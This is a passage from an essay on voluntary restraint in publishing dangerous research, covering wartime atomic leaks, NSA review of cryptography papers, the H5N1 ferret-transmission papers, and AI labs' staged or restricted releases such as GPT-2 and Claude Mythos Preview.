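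The colonel in command of Los Alamos complained that the newspaper had shown no responsibility, though his security chief thought nobody could have prevented the leak. Raper, the columnist, had apparently combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Groves stopped other newspapers from repeating the story, and the censors blocked a planned follow-up in *Time*. A voluntary system can still leave room for unofficial punishment. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to fight in the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

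Groves seems to have worried more about radio. In recollections reposted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information*, he describes a programme on the possibilities of an atomic explosion as potentially the most damaging leak. This was almost certainly Arthur Hale's broadcast in August 1944. Hale told about two million listeners that the army would split the atom and soon create a weapon, and he mentioned Pasco, the town near the plutonium works in Washington State. The agency that wrote the script had not checked it against the code, and nobody had explained the code to Hale. When the army questioned him, he said he hoped the Germans had heard him and would surrender.

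Raper had identified a place and a physicist, and Hale had revealed the physics involved. An enemy could have learned much more from the two reports together than from either alone. There is no sign that Germany or Japan acted on them, which Wellerstein attributes partly to luck. The United States had dozens of other secret weapons programmes, and an enemy agent would not have known that this one mattered most.

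### The *Tribune* and Midway

On 7 June 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the strength of the Japanese fleet before the battle of Midway. An attentive Japanese reader could have guessed that the Americans were reading Japan's coded messages. This report, which had nothing to do with the atomic bomb, alarmed the government more than any other press disclosure. It was the only violation of the voluntary press code by journalists that the government considered serious enough to prosecute under the Espionage Act.

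William Mitchell, the lawyer who investigated for the attorney general, reported in his memorandum *Censorship of Articles Written by Press Correspondents* (1942) that the case had a problem because the code's section on ships did not literally forbid the story, a point the Office of Censorship had conceded. The managing editor had relied on that wording and printed the story without asking anyone. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had travelled with the fleet, but nobody in Hawaii had made him sign the usual agreement to submit his articles to the navy. Mitchell thought that only naval experts could have spotted the problem with this article. The navy then refused to give a grand jury the secret evidence it needed, and in August the jury declined to indict anyone, which avoided a trial that might have revealed more to Japan than the article had.

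The *Tribune* had more information than Raper, but it also had a better excuse, because Price's code gave editors a list and they could reasonably treat anything not on it as safe to print. A more detailed list would have covered more stories, but, as Groves feared in 1943, it would also have revealed to more people what the government was hiding. The British committee's broad standing notices can avoid this problem, but only if editors suspect that a story is sensitive.

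### Spies and independent rediscovery

The most important secrets left the project through people who already had access to them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, and David Greenglass, an army machinist there, gave information to Soviet agents. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, this contributed to the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949. The project's official history claimed that quick action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The Federation of American Scientists calls that account flattering, which understates the error. Fuchs and Greenglass ignored a legal duty to keep quiet, and nothing Price asked of editors could have stopped them.

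After Hiroshima, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb tested how much an outsider could work out about it. According to Wellerstein, they read the pre-war literature and Smyth's official history, which the government had published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and wrote a book on nuclear fission. One chapter described implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core from all sides. The government had used implosion at Nagasaki and still classified even the word. An officer who had worked on the bomb suspected that the group had picked up hints from colleagues, so they may not have worked out the method entirely on their own.

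The authors agreed to send the War Department their manuscript, although they had no clear legal duty to do so. The reviewers at Los Alamos could not mark the dangerous sentences without confirming that they were correct, a problem that arose again in the *Progressive* case in 1979. The reviewers advised the department not to comment at all. Instead, an official went to Philadelphia and accused the authors of having seen secret reports, and the authors pointed out that "implosion" was in the dictionary.

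Groves insisted on removing the section on bomb design. The authors agreed, on the condition that he write a letter saying nobody suspected them of doing anything improper. Groves replied that he did not know enough about the matter to have an opinion.

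## What happened when cryptographers and virologists were asked to hold back results?

In the mid-1970s Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, was working on cryptography, the science of codes. He did not want to interfere with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, so he asked which areas to avoid. The agency's staff would not tell him, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), and he carried on without advice. The Los Alamos reviewers had faced a similar problem with the Pennsylvania physicists' manuscript, since an official who marks the dangerous parts confirms that they matter.

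In November 1976 Martin Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way for strangers to communicate in secret. Until then, both sides had needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver in advance. In the new scheme, each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key opens it. By the following summer Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a practical version, known as RSA. It relied on the fact that a computer can easily multiply two very large prime numbers, but nobody knew a quick way to recover the primes from the product.

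The NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had worked it out without seeing secret material. It was too late to do much to keep it secret. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope, and they received 7,000 requests.

### Threats, patents and grants

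In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer. He warned that the society and its authors could face prosecution under the arms export laws, which covered encryption, if they went ahead with talks at a symposium that autumn. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that the letter was his own idea.

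Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally publish. He promised that the university would defend Hellman but added that, if Hellman lost, it "can't go to jail for you". The lawyer also advised against letting graduate students present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October Hellman gave the talks himself while two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, stood on stage. The government took no action.

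The government did use legal force against inventors. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) describes the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus who invented an encryption device. Six months after the university applied for a patent, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the principles secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

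In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memorandum that using the export regulations to stop academic papers was an unconstitutional prior restraint (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). But the memorandum was not binding, and the NSA kept arguing that the regulations applied.

The NSA also tried to catch sensitive research before it began by reviewing grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation. The foundation agreed but would not accept objections without reasons. Early review could miss sensitive work because even the applicants may not know what they will find. Rivest used a foundation grant to develop RSA, and an internal NSA history describes his proposal as "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

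In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the probable results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously damage national security. The foundation funded both projects. It required Adleman to report anything that might need classifying and to hold it back for up to sixty days during a review. MIT objected to these terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones. MIT pointed out that it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA before publication, at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

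### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Admiral Bobby Inman took over the NSA as Meyer's letter went out. His advisers gave him three options: do nothing, ask for new legal powers or seek voluntary cooperation. He first tried for new powers, and the agency drafted a bill that would have let a board restrict cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. The bill made no progress because Congress and the White House wanted fewer controls on trade.

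Inman then went to talk to researchers at the University of California in Berkeley, where he and a hostile group of academics made no progress for an hour. Then the vice-chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth about the danger, and to say how they would deal with it. They asked for a go-between whom both sides could trust. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, agreed to be the go-between and convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980.

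The group's nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They neither sought nor received security clearances, so they could not test the agency's claim that open publication was dangerous, and they accepted it as a working hypothesis. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

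In 1981 they proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The NSA would return each one promptly with any suggested changes, cuts or delays, and would explain these "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

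This gave cryptographers less protection than British editors have. After consulting the technical societies, the agency that wanted secrecy would choose which research areas to cover, whereas in Britain the press members can block a new notice. The appeals committee improved on the British system, which has none, but researchers did not choose any of its members.

Hellman voted for the plan, which surprised people who remembered his public quarrel with the NSA. Davida cast the only vote against it. In a minority report he argued against any restraint, partly because nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one and that the agency would cite the group's report as proof that it needed controls.

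His fear was reasonable, because when many researchers seemed unwilling to cooperate, the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws, according to Pierce. The government never made review of academic papers compulsory, but in the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. He sued and won in the lower courts.

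### How many papers changed

Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure by 1982. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. Two years later the total was about 200. According to NSA figures in *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, the agency challenged nine of them, of which six were modified and three withdrawn.

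The agency objected to 4.5 percent of the papers, and every objection led to a change or a withdrawal. But these figures cover only people who had chosen to submit, as with the British editors who ask for advice.

Pierce, by contrast, says researchers had "all but officially ignored" the plan. That phrase comes from the journalist James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA, written when the procedure had barely started, and the later numbers don't fit it well. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 200 manuscripts in about three years would be a large share of its output. The actual share was probably somewhat lower, because the field was growing and some manuscripts may never have reached a journal.

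The NSA also had reservations. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might still be published. It disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, because by then the author's colleagues and the journal's referees could all have copies.

In a 1989 case, Xerox was seeking an export licence for a program and showed officials a paper on fast, cheap encryption by Merkle, who by then worked there. Xerox said that the NSA asked it not to publish the paper, although an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them passed it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who objected to the request and sent the paper to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network.

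Merkle wrote to those sites objecting to what Gilmore had done. Xerox and Merkle had both complied with the NSA, but one reader, Gilmore, had promised the agency nothing and made their restraint pointless. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue him. The NSA spokeswoman said at the time that the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers it received.

### Why the review faded

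Inman recalled that researchers used the procedure for about a decade before it "fell apart" because of an "explosion" in the uses of cryptography. In the 1970s the main customers for encryption were governments. Banks, software companies and ordinary computer users came later, and many of the people writing codes for them had no connection to the small group of academics who had agreed to the review. Delaying a paper also did more harm once businesses needed its results.

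The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that the procedure was still in effect and had produced only a few requests for changes, with no apparent lasting damage to academic research. Both accounts could be right, because a voluntary procedure can stop mattering without anyone abolishing it, as the Australian notices did.

The NSA also had less need to censor papers because it could influence which research the government funded and which codes became national standards. In the 1970s it had pushed for a shorter, weaker key in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used widely. It wanted 48 bits and settled for 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 256 times as many keys to try as the NSA had proposed, but Hellman still worried that this was too few.

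In hindsight, the danger was smaller than Inman had feared. Foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new methods, and people who did use them often made mistakes. Inman told Stanford Magazine that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach American companies, because thieves had since stolen parts of the F-35 fighter's design. The NSA understood codes better than anyone, but it had underestimated how much secrecy would harm people outside government.

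Hellman had regrets too. He still thought most of his decisions had been right, but he admitted that ego had driven him during the dispute, because he had "a tiger by the tail" and might never have as much influence again. Researchers who have made a breakthrough are not neutral judges of whether to publish it, and neither is an intelligence agency that benefits from other people's weak codes. This is a good argument for an appeals committee with members from neither side.

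Wallerstein left open whether the scheme could work in other sciences, but noted that cryptography was unusual. It had few researchers, most of whom knew each other, and few troublesome papers. It also had one government agency that used the science every day and could judge a manuscript quickly. Biology has hundreds of thousands of researchers and no such agency.

### The editors' statement of 2003

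The American government was less restrained in other fields. In August 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a single meeting on optical engineering, about eleven times as many as the NSA challenged in the early years of its review. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that security through secrecy would eventually weaken American technology. In 1985 President Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security required control over federally funded university research. The export laws remained an exception.

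Biologists had little reason to think about withholding results until the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. On 9 January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on whether journals might be helping terrorists. A group of editors, scientists and officials met the next day to draft a policy. The officials wanted scientists to regulate themselves and were not asking for new restrictions, but there was a real possibility that Congress would act. Eckard Wimmer, a virologist who signed the policy, said officials had warned them that the government might otherwise "put the screws on".

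In *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), the Journal Editors and Authors Group, which included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". They also promised to publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. Those two promises conflict when the dangerous part of a paper is its method. Nearly everyone at the meeting believed that some information was too dangerous to publish, but they admitted they could not define it.

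Editors rarely used this power. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that *PNAS* flagged 20 manuscripts in two months, less than one percent of its submissions, and published all of them unaltered. The American Society for Microbiology received 14,000 submissions to its eleven journals in 2001 and 2002. Two caused concern, and the society published both after minor changes. None of the 127 editors-in-chief in a later study had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone.

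Dangerous papers may be rare, or editors may have been unable to recognise them. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that after fifty years of studying pathogens he could not make that judgement and did not see how editors could. The editor of *PNAS*, who had signed the statement, believed that anything useful to terrorists would also be useful against them. An editor who believes this will almost never conclude that a paper's harm outweighs its benefit.

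Most journals did not set up a procedure. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues of 400 life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7 percent had a written policy on "dual-use" papers, those whose results could help people do harm as well as good, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

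Three British funders, including the Wellcome Trust, also began screening grant applications in 2005 for research that could be misused, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that institutions said little publicly about how they made such assessments. In 2004 the American government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that could advise on papers but not block their publication.

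### The bird-flu papers

By the end of 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's laboratory at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. With funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each laboratory produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people.

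By the time Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, his team had sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's had sent one to *Nature*. The American government didn't ask the NSABB to look at the papers until that autumn. Newspapers around the world soon reported the central discovery, that such a virus was possible, so the board could still protect only the details.

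The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December. Board members argued that a pandemic from such a virus could be more catastrophic than almost any other misuse of biology, so even a small chance of helping someone cause one was too great. They thought flu researchers and health officials with a real need should still get the full papers.

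Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other virologists objected that a similar virus might evolve naturally, and that laboratories testing poultry samples needed to know which genetic changes to look for. They also argued that cutting the details would not stop a skilled laboratory, which could work out many of them from published research. Critics replied that most countries with infected birds could not test samples fast enough to use the information.

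On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a sixty-day pause on this type of work so that governments could discuss it. The pause lasted a year, and there is no public sign that any of them broke it, which is impressive given that breaking it carried no penalty. But the field was small, and a laboratory that kept its promise could expect its main rivals to do the same. The pause also stopped only new experiments, and the two papers that had caused the dispute were already finished.

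### Nobody to keep the list

The editors of *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider cutting the details if the American government found a way to supply them to legitimate researchers, a sensible condition that nobody managed to meet.

Somebody would have had to decide who could see the withheld results, including officials and scientists in every country with infected poultry, and persuade all of them to keep the secret. Some of those countries had supplied the virus samples on which flu research depended and expected to share in the results. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, NSDD-189 also left American officials with only open publication or classification, unless they invoked export controls. Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

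The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the two team leaders and representatives of the journals. They concluded that they had no practical way to share the details selectively in the time required, and that it was better to publish the papers in full after a delay. The WHO had no means of enforcing secrecy, and although the NSABB could assess the danger, it had nothing to distribute and no list of recipients.

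Gregory Breit's wartime committee judged fission papers and passed the sensitive ones to a few researchers, but it dealt with a small group inside one country. In cryptography, the NSA came closest to filling this role because it had the expertise to judge manuscripts. But it had no arrangement for sharing withheld results with other academics, so an author who agreed to withdraw a paper lost both the credit and colleagues' comments.

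### The second vote

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further revision.

The majority gave several reasons. They had heard new evidence that the results could help countries monitor the virus, and they no longer thought the papers would immediately enable someone to cause harm. Fouchier, who had once described his virus as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, had also clarified that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Finally, no one had found a way to share the details selectively, so the choice was now between publishing everything and denying it to people who could use it.

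The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could still help someone do harm in the near future. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. The complaint deserves some weight because the NIH, which provided the board's staff and organised the meeting, had also paid for both studies and would have been embarrassed by a finding of serious danger. But the new evidence was relevant, and it would be hard to explain the second vote by the agenda alone.

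*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute delayed both papers by several months and made them far better known than most papers on flu. Nobody is publicly known to have misused either. That is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because few people have the skill to use such a paper and an attempt might never become public.

The Dutch government was the only one to use the law. It told Fouchier that sending his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States would be an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence under European rules. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. Erasmus went to court, arguing that the rules exempted basic research. A Dutch court ruled against it in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside in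 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

The Dutch government gave permission, so the case shows only that it could have delayed a paper the American board had already cleared. A refusal would also have had limited effect, because Kawaoka's paper was outside Dutch control and Fouchier's American reviewers had already read an earlier draft.

### What journals did next

*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, two types of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In every case, the editors and any outside advisers eventually favoured publication. They usually asked authors for more information about safety precautions and often printed a commentary on the benefits of the work.

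In one exception, the researchers themselves chose to withhold data. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin. No existing treatment seemed to work against it, so they planned to withhold its genetic sequence until there was one. Other scientists later found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence became public. Withholding a specific piece of data until a specific event is much easier to defend than withholding it indefinitely. But the secrecy also made it hard for other laboratories to check the mistaken assumption that no existing treatment would work.

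### Reviewing the work before it starts

The bird-flu dispute convinced American officials that they had to review dangerous experiments earlier. On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB met for its second vote, the government issued a policy requiring funding agencies to review certain experiments on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in force from 2015, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such work. In October 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted that pause in December 2017, after arranging for a health department panel to review the riskiest proposals before they are funded.

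In May 2024 the White House issued a single, broader policy to replace these arrangements. Researchers would have to identify risky projects when they applied for funding and include in their risk-reduction plans how they would communicate the results. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order halting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so laboratories faced strict penalties, including up to five years without federal grants, under a definition they found hard to apply.

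When a proposal is reviewed, there are no results to leak yet, and a scientist loses less by changing a plan than by withholding a finished paper. But the NSA approved Rivest's grant because his proposal gave no hint of RSA, and biologists can also get results they didn't expect. Funding rules also have little effect on laboratories that are privately financed or abroad. Research therefore still needs a second review before publication, and the American policies say much less about who should do it.

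International rules are weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but has no inspectors and no procedure for handling papers. In 2022 the WHO published a voluntary framework for governing risky life-science research, and in May 2024 its member states passed a resolution urging better management of biological risks in laboratories. Neither created an organisation that could hold the details of a paper and share them with people who need them.

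Some biologists have since tried to stop dangerous work before it produces any result to withhold. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed versions of those in natural life and which might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the 38 had been working towards such organisms and stopped. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away, so they published a long technical report on the danger. They accepted the attention hazard because the report might persuade other laboratories not to start.

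## What do AI researchers and companies already hold back, and does it work?

Machine learning researchers usually share what they find. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that early leaders in the field created this norm on purpose, so that others could check each advance and build on it. OpenAI departed from the norm in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but did not release the full version because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and automated spam. The model could turn a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes into a nine-paragraph news article.

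### GPT-2

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes but released them in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest in February. That version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI made each release decision itself, but it let four research organisations study the full model early. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew larger.

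Several other groups copied this caution, although OpenAI had no power over them. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model about as big as those already public.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, whom Crootof calls a "curious hacker", had built a copy independently and planned to publish it, but decided not to, in order to help establish norms for responsible release. In *Addendum*, a note evaluating his copy, he accepted that it would have less impact than the original, but still thought someone could use it as a shortcut to a more powerful model.

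Two master's students at Brown University copied OpenAI's GPT-2 and put the copy's weights (the trained parameters) online before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no experience with language models and needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They adapted code that Grover's developers had published to help people defend against fake news. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. They argued that OpenAI's delay achieved little because so many other people could do the same.

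Most of the groups known to have a copy of the full-size model kept it private, but it still became available about six months after OpenAI's announcement because one publisher released it. Press secrecy can fail in the same way when many newsrooms have a story and one of them publishes it.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". One of its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another had found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). OpenAI conceded that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could build their own copies. Since the students' copy was already online by then, GPT-2's limits probably explain the lack of visible misuse better than the delay does.

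OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Larger models had appeared by November, but it finished the planned schedule to give other developers a complete test case. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there weren't any, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, although that price seems to be for the smallest version.

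Other staged releases have gone worse. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Secrecy by default

OpenAI assumed it would eventually publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety non-profit in California, had adopted the opposite default in November 2018. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Staff could then pursue an idea without first working out whether it was safe to share.

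MIRI announced in December 2020 that its research under this policy had gone more slowly than it had hoped, and it wound down much of that work. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous out of circulation, or whether criticism from other researchers would have exposed the problems sooner. Losing that criticism is a real drawback of keeping results inside a small group.

Kosoy complained in 2020 that safety organisations might have internal policies on dangerous results but didn't seem to share or coordinate them. One reply suggested, as a rule of thumb, publishing a result only if it helped safety, relative to capabilities, more than future research as a whole would. Kosoy pointed out that a group whose work is usually much better than average by this measure can do harm by publishing a result that is only slightly better than average, because that result also brings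 powerful AI closer and leaves less time for the group's more useful work.

Conjecture, a London company that Leahy co-founded, published its internal policy in 2022. It classifies projects as secret (only named individuals may know about them), private (only named groups may know) or public. The restraint is voluntary for Conjecture, which makes these decisions itself, but not for its employees, whom it can discipline for breaking the rules. Publishing the policy gave other laboratories something to copy, but there is little public evidence about how well the policy has worked.

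The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to write norms for the whole field. OpenAI began working with it on the subject in June 2019, and the Partnership published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to describe possible harms in their papers and to make discussing them normal. It asked research leaders to review those harms earlier in a project and to praise people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to consider harms in peer review and to set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

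None of this specifies which results a researcher should withhold or who else may see them. Like the journal editors' statement of 2003, it leaves the hard judgement to whoever has the paper. It is probably most useful before a project starts, when changing course is easier.

### Safety reasons and business reasons

OpenAI had no product to protect when it held back GPT-2. By March 2023 it was selling access to its models, and its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons. The same month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress.

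Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has reportedly held back research mostly for commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former staff, that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said it had also stopped work that made its Gemini model look bad compared with rivals. The embargo could slow the spread of a dangerous capability, but only by accident, because it covers whatever competitors would find useful.

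A company might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that suits it for other reasons, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. She proposes that researchers describe what a system can do and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible.

When a company withholds instructions for making a virus, its safety reason is easy to believe because secrecy gives it little advantage over competitors. Capability findings are harder to judge because the author may think rival laboratories are the ones who shouldn't have them. Kosoy, who had nothing to sell, wanted to withhold results from the wider AI research community more than from the general public. A company that shared Kosoy's fears would therefore keep the same papers private as one that only wanted to beat its competitors.

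A company that withholds a result mainly for safety should be willing to show it to qualified outsiders who have no commercial interest in it, and to name an event that would let it publish. A company worried about its rivals has less reason to do either, so checking for both is one way to tell the two motives apart.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for the company's previous best model. Anthropic engineers with no security training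 asked the model for an attack overnight and had one by morning.

The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and the company later added about 150 more. Anthropic chose to restrict access although its safety policy did not require it, as the company noted in the model's system card, the document that describes a model and its test results.

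Anthropic withheld the model but published a lot about what it could do. Rival laboratories learned in April that a general-purpose model could reach this level without special training in hacking. For an idea hazard, that may be the most useful thing to know. Anthropic credited the jump in ability to its human researchers but said the details of their advance were too sensitive to publish. It admitted that withholding them made the claim hard to substantiate, and it gave outside reviewers more detail.

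Anthropic also withheld most of the flaws the model had found, because more than 99 percent of them were still unfixed. It published hashes of several withheld documents so that readers could check its claims later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but once the file is public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had the document when it published the hash. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

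Gregory Breit's committee also protected physicists' claims to the results they withheld, but the physicists had to trust the committee. A hash can prove, without a committee, that a result existed, although it can't show that the secrecy was justified. For its report on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic let technical staff read the redacted passages. It promised the same access to some external reviewers and asked them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a better check than most British editors get, but Anthropic presumably chose the reviewers.

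Anthropic had plausible business reasons here too. The announcement advertised its best model, and the partners would eventually pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. But Anthropic gave up sales to everybody else for a time and promised up to $100 million in free use. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have sold the model sooner, so the safety reason seems to have been real.

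Nine weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released a version to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but its safeguards passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with some attempts at distillation (training another model on a stronger one's answers). Blocking distillation protects the company from imitators, and it may also protect the public, because a copy might lack the same safeguards. Commercial and safety motives are therefore difficult to separate, even within one product.

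The arrangement has lasted, although US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. By November 2026, Anthropic was offering the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted security teams and life scientists, while everyone else could use Fable 5.2. Vetted teams can ask for the capabilities they need, so the restriction is less of a burden than an outright ban.

Some evidence suggests that the defenders used their head start. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. Epoch AI cautions that partners were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.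 The case that Mythos Preview was unusually dangerous rests more on its skill at turning flaws into attacks, where Epoch AI found a clear advance.

### When publication helps attackers

GPT-2's critics often borrowed their arguments from computer security, where coordinated disclosure is normal. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tentatively concluded in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that this practice often doesn't suit AI research.

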